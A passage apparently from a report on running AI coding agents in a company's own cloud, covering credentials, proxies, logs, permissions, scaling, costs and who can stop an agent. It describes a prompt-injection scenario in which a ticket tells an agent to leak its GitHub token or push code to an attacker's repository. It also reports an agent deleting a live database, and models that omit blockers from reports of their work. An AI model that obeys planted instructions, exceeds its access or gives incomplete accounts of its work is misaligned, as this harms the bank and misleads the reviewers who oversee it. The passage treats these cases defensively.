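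Here the agent has the role's permissions, not the developer's. The bank can limit the trust policy to one repository or one developer's email address, but it can't easily limit it to the agent, because the token identifies an environment and its creator. Ona would issue the same token whether a person, an agent or a harmful library ran the command.

Someone who copies the AWS credentials out of the environment can therefore use them for an hour at most, while the agent can log in again, as it must during a 24-hour job. If the environment logs in only when it starts, at 5 p.m., its credentials stop working at 6. The database password doesn't expire with them, so the bank has to change it separately or choose a database that accepts temporary AWS credentials directly.

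OIDC also makes the bank depend more on Ona's hosted service than the division between runner and management plane suggests. That service signs the tokens, and AWS trusts its signature. An attacker who could sign tokens as Ona could probably pose as an environment in the payments project and obtain the role's permissions, which would give them more access than a list of users and policies would.

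The same idea works in the other direction. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for AWS* describes how AWS can confirm the identity of a program running there so that the program receives an OpenAI access token. A company can then call OpenAI's models without storing a permanent key.

### Keeping the secret outside the environment

Code in the environment can read and copy even temporary credentials. A proxy prevents this by keeping the secret outside the environment.

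OpenAI offers such a proxy for the sandboxes it hosts for outside developers. The developer stores a GitHub token in a vault and lists the sites that may receive it. Inside the sandbox, the variable that would normally hold the token contains a placeholder. When the agent sends GitHub a request containing the placeholder, a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real token. If hostile text causes the agent to print the variable or send it to another site, only the placeholder leaks.

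This fills a gap Codex cloud had in June, when an agent couldn't use a protected secret while it worked. But its limits matter to the bank. The proxy handles only encrypted web requests, so it can't log in to an ordinary database. Amazon's services generally require signed requests, which code in the sandbox can't produce with the placeholder. Deleting a token from the vault also doesn't cancel it at GitHub.

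OpenAI's vault also doesn't supply secrets to environments that customers host themselves. For those, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises customers to set up their own proxy. One key, which connects the environment to OpenAI, has to stay readable inside it, so OpenAI makes that key work only for that connection.

| | Long-lived key in an environment variable | Temporary credentials through OIDC | Proxy that adds the secret |
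|---|---|---|---|
| What code in the environment can read | The real key | Real credentials that expire | A placeholder |
| How long a stolen copy works elsewhere | Until the key expires or someone revokes it | An hour by default on AWS | It doesn't work elsewhere |
| What it works with | Almost any tool | Cloud providers and other services that accept OIDC | Web requests that carry the secret in a header |
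| Availability in a customer's own cloud | Yes | Yes, with Ona's Enterprise plan | Only if the customer sets up a proxy |
| What the agent can do while it is running | Anything the key permits | Anything the role permits | Anything the secret permits at the approved sites |

A personal GitHub token created through Ona lasts 30 days by default, so a thief could use it for up to 720 times as long as a one-hour credential. The last row is nearly the same for all three because hiding a credential or shortening its lifetime doesn't reduce what the agent can do with it. A proxy would have done little to protect PocketOS if it had attached the same all-powerful token to the agent's requests.

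### What the logs record

Ona said in November 2026 that its audit log records who did what, to which resource and when. The log covers administrative changes, the creation and deletion of environments, and security events such as issuing or retrieving a credential, but not routine status changes. When Veto reports a blocked program, the entry can include the program's name but not the full command, which might contain a password. The bank might therefore see that Veto stopped a database tool, but not which table the agent was trying to empty.

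The agent's actions inside other systems appear only in those systems' own logs, if at all. GitHub would record the refund fix under the developer's name, because the agent used the developer's credentials. The bank can match Ona's log with Amazon's by having the login command label each AWS session, for example with the environment's ID.

None of this explains why an agent acted. OpenAI makes the same point about ordinary security logs, which show that a program started or a file changed, but not why. Codex's optional event feed helps more because it can also include the user's request and the connections that network rules allowed or blocked. At OpenAI, an AI agent uses these records to investigate alerts about Codex and passes its analysis to the security team.

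The feed omits the text of users' requests unless the company chooses to include it. OpenAI's list of exported events also includes only a snippet of each tool's output, so a hostile sentence near the end of a long web page might be missing. Even a complete record shows only what the model received and produced. If the agent reads a ticket containing a hostile instruction and uploads a file in its next step, the instruction is very likely the cause, but the investigator can only infer this from the order of events. Any explanation the model wrote is also a clue, but it may be wrong.

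### A permission set for the refund fix

If the agent worked under the developer's account, it would have far more access than the refund fix needs. The bank can instead run the job as an automation under a service account, which Ona's *Service accounts* defines as a non-human identity with its own credentials. Ona then attributes the work to the service account, which also makes the logs clearer.

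The service account needs a GitHub token, and Ona's instructions specify one that covers every repository its owner can access. The bank should therefore create a separate GitHub account for the agent and give it access only to the payments repository. If an engineer created the token from their own account, the agent would have the engineer's access and its commits would show the engineer's email address.

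| System | Identity | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Separate account for the agent | Read the payments code, push new branches, open pull requests | Other repositories; changes to the main branch without review; secrets in builds of unreviewed branches |
| Package registry | Token attached to the service account | Download libraries | Publish or delete libraries |
| Test database | AWS role through OIDC, then a database account for this job | Read and change a copy of the payments tables | Other teams' tables; live data |
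| Jira | Separate account for the agent | Read payments tickets and comment on them | Other tickets; edits and deletions |
| Network | The VM | These systems, the model, and the addresses AWS and Ona need | Everything else |

The rule about builds exists because the agent's token can change the files that control GitHub's automated builds. Without the rule, the agent could push a branch whose build prints the bank's other secrets before any colleague had looked at the branch.

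Suppose the agent wrongly decides that the test data is corrupt and empties every table it can reach. It destroys the copy of the payments tables, which the bank replaces, and the other two teams lose nothing. If the agent mistakenly tries to overwrite the main branch or publish a broken library, GitHub or the registry blocks it.

A repeat of the PocketOS accident is harder to rule out. If the database password stops working, the agent may search the repository for another one, and the permission set won't protect the database if somebody left an administrator's password in an old script. The bank has to search the code for forgotten credentials before it gives the agent access.

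Malicious instructions are harder to guard against. Suppose the customer who reported the refund problem is an attacker, and writes in the ticket that any AI agent working on it should send its GitHub token to a web address "for debugging". The firewall blocks that address. But the attacker could instead tell the agent to post the token as a comment on the ticket, which the permission set lets it do. If the agent does so and customers can see comments on their tickets, the attacker can use the token from anywhere to access the payments code until the bank revokes it.

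The bank can close this route by taking away the agent's permission to comment and having a developer reply to the customer. A proxy that kept the GitHub token out of the environment would also protect the token. Neither measure would protect the code, because the firewall has to let the agent reach GitHub, and the attacker can have a repository there. If the ticket contains a token for that repository and an instruction to push the payments code to it, the firewall treats the push like any other connection to an approved site. To stop that, the bank would need a proxy that checks which repository each request is for.

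## How are many agents run and checked at once, and what does it cost?

The refund fix needed one agent for one ticket. If it goes well, the bank will want agents to work through the rest of its backlog, perhaps 200 tasks a day.

### Why each agent gets its own environment

Suppose the bank runs the refund fix and the library upgrade at the same time, in the same folder on the same VM. The first agent runs the tests while the second is still renaming functions. The tests fail because of the unfinished renaming, but the first agent looks for the fault in its refund code. Both agents may also try to start a database on the same network port, or one may reset test data that the other is using.

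Git can give each agent its own copy of the files on one machine, but the agents still share ports, databases, memory and disk space. According to Ona's *Capacity planning*, each agent session runs in its own environment, which also keeps those resources separate.

Separate environments don't prevent every conflict. If two agents change the same function, each change can pass its own tests, and the conflict may appear only when someone tries to merge the second pull request.

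### Starting work without a person

Ona calls its background jobs Automations. Ona's *Background automations* lists four ways to start one: by hand, on a schedule, when something happens to a pull request, or through a webhook, a message one web service sends another about an event. An Automation's steps run one after another in the same environment. A step can be a prompt for the agent or a fixed command, such as one that runs the tests.

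People can also start agents from an issue tracker. In Linear, a tracker similar to Jira, they can assign an issue to the agent or mention the agent in a comment, as Ona's *Configure Linear* explains. The agent reads the issue, does the work and posts its progress there. If someone starts the agent on a colleague's issue, it works with the colleague's permissions, so it may have access that the person who started it lacks.

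Error reports usually take longer to reach an agent. Ona's *Automations in practice* describes a template for Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. The agent looks up the past day's unresolved errors, picks the most frequent one that nobody is working on, traces it to a line of code, fixes it and opens a pull request. This Automation starts by hand or on a schedule. If it runs at nine each morning, an error that first appears at 9:05 waits almost a day. For a faster response, the bank's monitoring system could start an Automation through Ona's programming interface and pass it the error details.

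Another template runs every weekday morning. The agent looks at up to five of a developer's highest-priority issues, chooses the first one it judges feasible and opens a draft pull request. If none is feasible, it stops and reports why. Ona suggests labelling suitable issues so that the agent chooses only from those.

Codex can schedule future work for itself and wake up automatically to do it, according to OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything*. Ona adds a prepared machine in the customer's cloud for each run and a way to run the same job across many repositories.

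### Prebuilds and warm pools

Each of those machines needs the right libraries, compiled code and test data before its agent can start. Ona can prepare these in advance with a prebuild. Once a day, the runner creates a temporary environment, builds the Dev Container and runs the setup tasks the team has chosen. It saves a snapshot of the container's files and deletes the temporary environment. New environments start from the latest successful snapshot and fetch the newest code.

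A prebuild snapshot expires after seven days, according to Ona's *Prebuilds*, while the prepared containers in Codex cloud expire after 12 hours. If setup takes ten minutes, starting 200 agents a day from a prebuild saves about 33 hours of machine time daily.

By default, if a setup task fails during a prebuild, Ona shows a warning but still counts the prebuild as successful. If the task that fills the payments database failed overnight, all 200 agents could start with an empty database, and many would waste time on test failures unrelated to their tasks. The team can prevent this by marking the task as required, so that the whole prebuild fails if the task does.

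Even with a prebuild, AWS has to start a VM and load the snapshot. This takes 30 to 50 seconds for a smaller project and can take minutes for a large one. A warm pool avoids most of that wait by keeping machines running with the snapshot already loaded. Ona's *Warm Pools* claims this cuts startup for large projects from minutes to about ten seconds, though any setup commands that run after the environment starts add to that time.

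An administrator sets a minimum and a maximum size for the pool. If the maximum is five and two machines are running, Ona keeps the other three prepared but switched off. It can start one of these in a minute or two when demand rises, compared with about five minutes for a new machine. If the minimum is zero, the pool can shut down its last running machine after at least 30 minutes without a new environment, and the next person or agent then has to wait for a cold start.

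Saving five minutes matters a lot to a developer waiting to look at a pull request, but it's less than 3% of a three-hour agent task. Warm pools also can't handle a large burst of tasks. Ona recommends a maximum of three to five warm machines for teams of more than 30 engineers, so if 200 tasks start together, nearly all will start cold.

### How many machines do 200 tasks need?

If each of the 200 tasks takes three hours, the daily total is:

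200 × 3 = 600 machine-hours

600 ÷ 24 = 25 machines on average

Twenty-five machines are enough only if the work is spread evenly over 24 hours. If tasks arrive evenly over an eight-hour working day, 25 tasks start each hour and each lasts three hours, so 75 run at once for much of the day. Starting every task at nine requires 200 machines until noon and none after that.

| When the tasks start | Most machines running at once | When the last task finishes |
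|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 24 hours | 25 | Work is continuous |
| Evenly over an eight-hour working day | 75 | About three hours after the working day ends |
| All at 9 a.m. | 200 | Noon |
| From 9 a.m., with at most 25 running at once | 25 | 9 a.m. the next day |

The last row corresponds to one of Ona's limits. On the Enterprise plan, an Automation can work on at most 25 repositories at once and 1,000 in a single run, according to Ona's *Plans and limits*. If the 200 tasks are the same library upgrade in 200 repositories, a single Automation would take a full day. Administrators set these limits separately for each Automation, so the bank could probably finish sooner by dividing the repositories among several. Customers who need higher limits can also contact Ona's sales team.

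The default small runner on AWS supports up to 300 running environments and 5,000 in total, including stopped ones. These limits exist partly because the runner has to coordinate the environments. Its main program has one virtual processor and 3 GB of memory, and many simultaneous agent sessions can overload it even when the number of environments is well below the limit. A large runner can have up to five copies of that program, each with four times the processing power.

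Network addresses are another constraint. Each environment on AWS uses one private address and keeps it while stopped, so the bank needs an address for every environment it hasn't deleted. If it created 200 environments a day and deleted none, it would reach 5,000 in 25 days. Ona warns that enlarging the network later is complex.

AWS can also run short of the requested machine type, most likely when hundreds of machines start at once. For large installations, Ona recommends spreading environments over at least three groups of data centres and considering reserved capacity.

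A customer could outgrow a small runner quickly. Ona reported in June 2026 that weekly agent sessions had risen 13-fold since the start of the year, which means they doubled about every six weeks. At that rate, the bank's average of 25 machines would grow to 325 in just over five months. Without a starting figure, though, the rise could be from 100 sessions a week to 1,300 or from 100,000 to 1.3 million. If Ona counts each repository in an Automation run as a session, a few customers with large scheduled jobs could also explain much of the increase.

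### What 200 tasks a day cost

Ona estimates that an AWS machine with four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory costs about $140 a month to run continuously in Northern Virginia. That is roughly $0.19 an hour, so 600 machine-hours a day cost about $115, or 58 cents a task. At this hourly rate, the total is the same whether the bank runs 25 machines all day or 200 for three hours.

Storage can cost more than the machines. AWS charges around $0.08 a month per gigabyte of disk, so an 80 GB disk costs $6.40 a month. The bank pays only about $5 a day in total for disks while the agents are working. But if it keeps each disk for a week after the environment stops, it pays for 1,400 idle disks at any time. Those cost about $295 a day, more than twice the cost of running the machines. The bank would save that money by deleting finished environments promptly.

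Model usage is a separate expense, and usually a larger one. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding work and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use. Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI charges much less, $0.40 per million tokens, for cached input, meaning the parts of a prompt that its servers have recently processed (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

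Cached input matters because the harness sends the growing record of the job with every request. Suppose a three-hour task uses 10 million input tokens, of which 9.5 million are cached, and 100,000 output tokens. These are assumptions, and real tasks vary widely. At Astra's prices, the cost of one task is:

0.5 × $8 + 9.5 × $0.40 + 0.1 × $40 = $11.80

| Cost for 200 tasks a day | Per day |
|---|---|
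| Machines, for 600 hours | $115 |
| Disks while the agents work | $5 |
| Disks of stopped environments, if the bank keeps each for a week | $295 |
| One idle warm machine, running all day | $5 |
| Model usage with GPT-6.2 Astra | $2,360 |

The table leaves out Ona's fees and network charges. Under these assumptions, the model costs about twenty times as much as the machines. If tasks used a tenth as many tokens, the model would still cost about twice as much as the machines. Without caching, the daily model bill would be $16,800.

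The choice of model therefore affects the total cost much more than the choice of machine. Sol's prices for new input and output are a quarter of Astra's, so it might cut the model bill to about $590 a day if it used the same number of tokens and had a similar discount for cached input. Rojas reports that Sol nearly matches Astra on one measure in FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark built by Cognition. The bank could try Sol on routine upgrades and keep Astra for harder tasks.

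A warm machine is cheap compared with any of this. It costs $140 a month whether or not anyone uses it, while a prepared machine that is switched off incurs only the cost of its disk space. Ona estimates that a pool of up to three machines that shrinks to zero outside working hours would cost about $70 to $100 a month, compared with $280 for two machines that run all the time.

### What budgets don't block

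Administrators can give each user a monthly budget in Ona, but according to Ona's *User budgets*, a user who exceeds it can keep creating environments and running agents. Ona highlights that user on the administrators' cost page and shows the user their own usage in the chat. Service accounts can also keep running after they exceed their budgets, which matters more because nobody may be watching the chat during a scheduled job.

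Ona does stop users from exceeding its limits on the number of environments. Ona's *Environment limits* says each user can have 10 environments running and 50 in total by default, and administrators can set either limit anywhere from 1 to 100. But even within the default limit, ten agents working around the clock would complete 80 three-hour tasks a day, with a model bill of about $940 in the example above. The bank would have to set a firm limit on model spending with its model provider or at its own gateway.

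Enterprise administrators can also have Ona stop environments that exceed a maximum lifetime, even while an agent is working. This prevents a forgotten agent from running for weeks, though it could cut off a long migration.

### Who reads 200 pull requests a day?

If each task produces a pull request that takes 15 minutes to review, the bank needs 50 hours of review a day, or more than six full-time reviewers. If each review takes an hour, it needs 25 full-time reviewers, the same as the average number of machines running over 24 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, even the 15-minute reviews would cost $5,000 a day, about twice as much as the model.

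Stripe's 1,000 agent-written pull requests a week are about the same workload, so a large company can evidently merge that many. But the number merged doesn't show how carefully people read them or how many others they rejected. Ona recommends reviewing an agent's pull request like any other and treating drafts as "a starting point, not a finished product". Its daily template runs whether or not anyone has reviewed the last draft. If a draft needs changes, the next run picks a different issue, so a developer who ignores the drafts for two weeks could return to ten of them.

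If agents get 90% of these tasks right, 20 of the 200 pull requests will be wrong on an average day. Some will fail their tests, but others will pass and look much like the 180 good ones. Reviewers have to find those, and they'll probably start with the agent's own account of what it did.

That account may leave out something important. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

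In the refund fix, for example, the agent might need a file of real refund formats that isn't in the repository. It could invent a few examples, write code that handles them and report that all the tests pass. The report would be true, but the reviewer wouldn't know nobody had tested the code against the real formats. If this happened in one task in fifty, the bank would receive four such reports a day.

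OpenAI also reported that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Ona runs the Codex harness, so its customers may benefit too, but the bank should check that its environments have a version of Codex with those instructions. Reviewers will still need to catch the remaining omissions, which are hard to spot because the report looks complete.

The bank can run some checks that don't rely on the agent's report. Ona's *Configure Automations* recommends fixed commands for validation and prompts for changes that require judgment. One command could confirm that the refund file exists before the agent starts, and another could run the tests afterwards and save the full output. A second agent could also review the code, as Codex does for OpenAI's own pull requests, though it might miss the same things as the first.

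Ona advises customers to try an Automation on one or a few repositories and inspect the results before expanding it. The bank can then match the number of tasks to the number of changes its team has time to review. If the team can review 40 a day, the bank can cap a daily Automation at 40 repositories and leave the other 160 for later runs.

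## Who controls what when OpenAI runs the agent and the customer runs the machine?

The bank's reviewers decide which changes to merge, but an agent can do a lot before it opens a pull request. Control over that earlier work depends on who runs the harness and who runs the machine. Under what OpenAI calls "customer-controlled execution," the customer controls the machine, but OpenAI can still control much of the rest.

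By late 2026, a company could use Codex in three main ways. OpenAI could run everything. The company could supply the machine while OpenAI ran the harness, an option OpenAI introduced with the public beta of its Agents API on 10 September 2026. Or the company could run both the harness and the machine in its own cloud, using Codex Agent on an Ona runner, and call a model hosted elsewhere.

### From a ticket to a command on the bank's machine

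The Agents API lets a company's own software start Codex agents, send them tasks and receive their results. Suppose the bank writes a small application that hands refund tickets to agents this way, and wants the commands to run in its own cloud. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* sets out the connection:

1. The application asks OpenAI to create a session, choosing a model, instructions and a working folder. OpenAI returns an ID for the session, an ID for the environment and an address to connect to.
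2. The application starts a VM in the bank's cloud with the payments code and tools on it. It also starts the executor there, a program that comes with the command-line version of Codex.
3. The executor identifies itself with the environment's ID and a restricted key. It then opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both ends can send messages at any time.
4. The application sends the ticket to OpenAI. The harness, on OpenAI's servers, calls the model, which requests a test run.
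5. The harness sends that request over the open connection. The executor runs the tests on the bank's VM and sends back the output.
6. The harness adds the output to the session and calls the model again, until the model replies without requesting another action.

If the invoice repair ran this way, its five calls to the model would stay inside OpenAI's systems, while each of its four actions would be sent to the bank's VM, which would return the result. The tests could use the bank's internal database directly because they would run on the bank's network. OpenAI's tunnel for private MCP servers didn't allow that direct access.

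The bank's firewall has to allow outgoing connections to two OpenAI addresses and no incoming connections. That keeps strangers from connecting, but the executor still runs the commands the harness sends it. The application has a second, more powerful key that lets it send input to sessions. Anyone who stole this key could presumably give an agent new instructions to carry out inside the bank's network. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep that key outside the environment, where the agent's code can't read it.

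Commands go straight from the harness to the executor, so the application can't check each one. The bank has to set limits on the machine and the network instead. It can also turn on automatic review, which restricts network access and normally lets the agent write only in its working folder. But automatic review works only if Codex can create a sandbox inside the bank's container, and a tightly locked container may not allow that.

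For the riskiest actions, the bank can use function tools, which do go through its application. The agent might have no database password, only a tool called "reset the payments tables". When the model requests that tool, the bank's code decides whether to allow it, runs it if so, and returns the result. This would have protected the other two teams' tables in the shared test database. The bank has to keep that code running, though, or the agent can be left waiting for a response.

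Whoever runs the harness also decides how to assemble the prompt and when to shorten the session record. With the Agents API, OpenAI runs the harness and keeps changing it as new models come out, though developers can read its open-source code. On an Ona runner, the harness is a program installed in the environment, and an older environment keeps its older version.

### Starting the machine, stopping it and keeping the files

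In the self-hosted arrangement, the bank's software has to start the VM. The executor reconnects by itself if the link drops, but if the whole VM fails, the bank's software has to start another, restore the files and run the executor again with the same address. Each session needs its own executor, so 200 tasks a day would mean going through this startup 200 times, although every session can use the same image.

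OpenAI keeps the session even if the machine is gone, so the conversation can remain after the files are lost. Suppose the agent renames forty functions and the VM fails before the agent commits the changes. The agent then resumes on a fresh copy of the code, but its session history shows the functions as already renamed. The next test run will probably expose the problem, but the bank pays for the work twice.

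OpenAI tells developers to coordinate incoming work and confirm that no command is pending before the application shuts down the VM. Otherwise the application might stop the VM when the refund fix finishes, just as a developer asks for one more change.

With an OpenAI-hosted sandbox, OpenAI creates the machine, connects it and keeps it alive between turns. If activity and keep-alive signals stop for an hour, OpenAI may delete the sandbox, and customers can't change that limit. They can still download files that the agent saved in a particular output folder. The largest hosted sandbox has four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory, the same as the AWS machine in the cost example. Unlike Codex cloud in June, hosted sandboxes have internet access on by default, so a cautious developer has to turn it off or list up to 100 permitted sites.

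Ona's runner does the same work on machines in the customer's account. A customer could also use one of OpenAI's sandbox partners. Some of them may suit a bank, since OpenAI mentions deployment inside a customer's VPC as an option. OpenAI named nine partners at the launch, including Cloudflare, Vercel and Oracle. Ona wasn't among them, although OpenAI had owned it for a month.

### What changed in OpenAI's own cloud

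Most people who use Codex don't write software to control it. For them, OpenAI announced new cloud environments at its DevDay conference on 29 September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the event, reports that users can continue tasks on a phone, in a browser or on a desktop computer.

According to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's documentation, the user sets up an environment by choosing GitHub repositories, and Codex works out which languages, tools and services the project needs. Codex then prepares and tests the setup, and the user checks and publishes it. Each new task starts from the published environment in its own workspace.

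An existing task keeps its files, including uncommitted changes and any tools the agent installed. Codex cloud's earlier cache didn't keep these, so the change is an improvement for work like the bank's database migration. OpenAI still recommends committing important work. Updating the published environment affects only new tasks, so a task lasting weeks keeps its old software, much as it would on one of Ona's long-lived machines.

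The new environments can also use a secret without exposing it to the agent, through the same kind of placeholder and proxy that OpenAI offers in the Agents API.

They can even reach a company's private network through Tailscale, whose software links computers in different places into one private network. An administrator creates a reusable key, and the VM for each new task uses it to join the network. OpenAI added this feature without telling Tailscale, which says its staff found out when the product launched and asked each other whether anyone had worked on it.

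The connection has limits that would affect the payments tests. Codex can reach internal web services directly, but a database connection would have to go through a proxy, and SSH logins don't work. The refund fix needed a handful of systems, but Tailscale warns that Codex could reach nearly everything on the customer's private network unless the customer labels its machines and writes rules for them.

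By October, Codex cloud could do much of what it couldn't do in June, and the customer didn't have to run a machine. But the new features don't help a bank that won't put its code on OpenAI's computers.

The new environments arrived seven weeks after the purchase of Ona closed, but VeitB doesn't mention Ona when announcing them. OpenAI doesn't mention Ona in its Agents API announcement either, and says the hosted sandboxes use the infrastructure that already powered Codex and ChatGPT. Ona's engineers may have worked on either release, but neither announcement gives any evidence of it.

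### How much code leaves with the prompts?

The model had to receive one short file for the invoice repair, regardless of where the repository was, but it has to receive much more for 200 tasks a day.

The cost example assumed that a three-hour task sends 500,000 new input tokens, leaving out the text that the harness sends again with each request. A line of code is very roughly ten tokens. If half of the new text is code and the rest is test output, instructions and so on, one task sends:

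250,000 ÷ 10 = 25,000 lines of code

At that rate, 200 tasks send 5 million lines a day. Much of that would be repetition, because many agents read the same central files. But if the payments service has 500,000 lines and the tasks cover most of its parts, the model provider could receive nearly all of the code, in pieces, within a few days, even though the bank never moved the repository.

The model also receives command output. Suppose a test fails and prints the program's settings, including the database password. In the self-hosted arrangement, the executor returns that output to OpenAI, and the password becomes part of the session OpenAI stores. On an Ona runner with AWS, the password would go to the model provider in the prompt and probably into the conversation database in the bank's own account. Either way, the bank has to change the password.

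The bank has a better chance of catching this with Ona, because the harness runs in the bank's cloud and calls the model over the network. The bank can route those calls through its gateway and block any that contain something resembling a password. With the Agents API, both the harness and the model run at OpenAI, so the bank's gateway has no model calls to inspect. The bank's best protection is then to keep real customer data and unnecessary passwords off the machine.

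### What the provider keeps, and where

OpenAI stores Agents API sessions so that an agent can continue later without the developer rebuilding the conversation. Customers can delete these sessions. According to OpenAI's *Agents API*, data residency is available only in the United States. Even with a self-hosted sandbox, the service doesn't support Zero Data Retention, OpenAI's arrangement for customers who don't want it to store their prompts and responses.

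That could rule out the Agents API for the bank's Frankfurt team. The VM, repository and database could all be in Germany while OpenAI kept a record in the United States of everything the agent read and every result it received.

The harness that Bolin described resends the whole record with each request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. When OpenAI hosts the harness and keeps the session, customers can no longer avoid that storage. A bank with a Zero Data Retention agreement could presumably still avoid it by using Codex Agent on Ona.

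The terms that apply depend on whose account the model requests use. Ona's *Model access* describes an earlier arrangement in which Ona supplied the models by default, and only Enterprise customers with a particular need could bring their own provider. By November, customers with AWS and Google Cloud runners had to arrange their own access, which is more work but lets them negotiate data retention directly with the provider. On Ona Cloud, developers could use Codex through their own ChatGPT plans by connecting their accounts, and an employer would want to know which terms covered its code when they did.

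AWS customers can also use Codex through Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its models and Codex were coming to AWS, initially as a limited preview. Codex users log in with AWS credentials and send their model requests through Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026). Customers can use private network connections and record the requests in CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity.

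With an Ona runner and Bedrock, the bank could therefore keep the VM, the conversations and the model requests within AWS. The model would still read the code, but because AWS already runs the bank's machines, the bank might not have to send its code to another company. It would need to check Bedrock's terms on what, if anything, OpenAI can see, and whether its chosen model is available in a European region. The agent would also run slightly slower, because Ona offers Codex's faster mode with some providers but not with Bedrock.

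OpenAI and Amazon have also built a service for running agents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* describes a system that runs inside Bedrock and keeps track of an agent's earlier actions, tool results and approvals. Bedrock Managed Agents appears in 凤凰网's list of DevDay releases. A company that already trusts AWS with its data could move the session history there too, without having to run a harness.

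The same list includes OpenAI Private Intelligence, which 凤凰网 describes as a way to run safety checks without storing customers' content. AI companies often keep prompts for a while to check for misuse, and Private Intelligence could remove that reason for keeping them. The Agents API would still need to store sessions so that agents can resume.

### Who can stop the agent?

The table compares the three arrangements. The first column describes the sandboxes that OpenAI hosts for the Agents API.

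| | OpenAI-hosted sandbox | Customer's machine with the Agents API | Codex Agent on an Ona runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | OpenAI | OpenAI | The customer's VM |
| Starting and stopping the machine | OpenAI | The customer's software | Ona's runner, in the customer's account |
| Session history | OpenAI | OpenAI | On AWS, a database in the customer's account |
| Repository | A copy on OpenAI's machine | The customer's machine | The customer's VM |
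| Code the model reads | OpenAI | OpenAI | The model provider the customer chooses |
| Secrets | OpenAI's vault, or variables the agent can read | The customer's own store or proxy | Ona's secret store, or the customer's own through OIDC |
| Logs | Session events from OpenAI | Session events from OpenAI; the customer's machine and network logs | Ona's audit log; the customer's machine, network and gateway logs |
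| Off-switch | Deleting the session at OpenAI | Stopping the machine and deleting the session at OpenAI | Stopping the VM, through Ona or directly in the cloud account |

Closing the stream of progress reports doesn't stop a task in a hosted sandbox. The customer can ask OpenAI to delete the session, but the request may fail while a command is still finishing, and OpenAI advises waiting and trying again. That works for routine cleanup but may be too slow in an emergency, since the agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in nine seconds. In that case the customer may do better to revoke the agent's GitHub token and change the database password it uses. Customers can also send an agent new instructions during a task, but this works only if the agent follows them.

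When the bank uses the Agents API with its own VM, it can switch off the VM immediately, which ends every command running there. The harness is still running at OpenAI, and it can call remote MCP tools without a VM. If the bank has connected Jira as a remote tool, the agent may be able to keep commenting on tickets until the bank also ends the session. The bank can avoid this by running the Jira MCP server on the VM. The agent then reaches Jira through the executor on the VM, so it loses access when the VM stops.

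On an Ona runner, the harness and the commands run on the same VM, so stopping the VM ends both. The bank can stop it from its AWS account even if Ona's dashboard is unavailable.

In every arrangement, the model provider can stop the agent by withdrawing the model, as Ona's customers discovered when Anthropic withdrew its models. The agent then can't choose another action, but anything it has already started keeps running. The bank's six-hour data conversion, for example, would continue until it finished or Ona stopped the environment for inactivity.

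## Why buy Ona instead of building the technology or renting it?

OpenAI had arranged for agents to work on other companies' machines eight weeks before it announced the purchase. On 15 April 2026 it updated its Agents SDK, a software kit for developers building their own agents. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) lists seven sandbox suppliers that the kit supports: Blaxel, Cloudflare, Daytona, E2B, Modal, Runloop and Vercel. Developers could also connect their own sandboxes.

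The kit already met some of the needs OpenAI described in June. A developer can describe the agent's workspace once, including its input files and output folders, and use that description with any of the suppliers. If a sandbox fails or expires, the kit can restore the agent's state in a new one from the last checkpoint. OpenAI also criticised managed agent services because they can "constrain where agents run and how they access sensitive data". So it isn't obvious why OpenAI needed to own a company like Ona.

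### What OpenAI could have rented

The suppliers specialised in different things. According to MCP Directory's *AI Code Sandbox 2026*, Cloudflare suited short jobs that need a fast response, Modal suited Python code that needs graphics processors, and Daytona gave an agent a persistent workspace. E2B designed its sandboxes for agents from the start. When the kit came out, Brockman (2026) promised in *E2B is now supported in the OpenAI Agents SDK* that each agent would get its own isolated sandbox with no infrastructure to set up.

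E2B also runs sandboxes in a customer's own cloud, which makes it the closest alternative to Ona. In November 2026, E2B described an enterprise service that it installs and monitors in the customer's AWS, Google Cloud or Azure account. Saved sandboxes and logs stay in the customer's network, and source files go there without passing through E2B's systems. E2B receives only anonymised figures, such as processor and memory use. It may not have offered all of this in April.

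E2B divides data much as Ona does between its runner and management plane, and E2B supports Azure, where Ona has no runner. But E2B's customers control their sandboxes through code and a command-line tool. To use E2B for the refund fix, the bank would need software that takes the Jira ticket, starts a sandbox, fetches the payments code, supplies the right credentials and opens the pull request. With Ona, a developer opens the payments project and chooses Codex.

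| | E2B in the customer's cloud | Ona runner |
|---|---|---|
| Supported clouds | AWS, Google Cloud, Azure | AWS, Google Cloud |
| Installation | E2B, after the customer grants it access | The customer, from Ona's template |
| Upkeep | E2B | Ona updates the runner software; the customer upgrades the infrastructure |
| Main way to use it | Code and a command-line tool | A dashboard, with code and a command-line tool as alternatives |
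| Starting agents from tickets or on a schedule | Software the customer writes or buys | Built in |

OpenAI could therefore have rented the machines and written the rest itself. The rest was what Ona had spent years developing.

### Experience and time

OpenAI gave Ona's experience as a reason for the purchase, calling it "directly relevant to the next phase of Codex". Ona had 79 people, according to *OpenAI Acquires Ona* (2026), a post on a blog about Codex. The team had already made some expensive mistakes, including spending years on Kubernetes.

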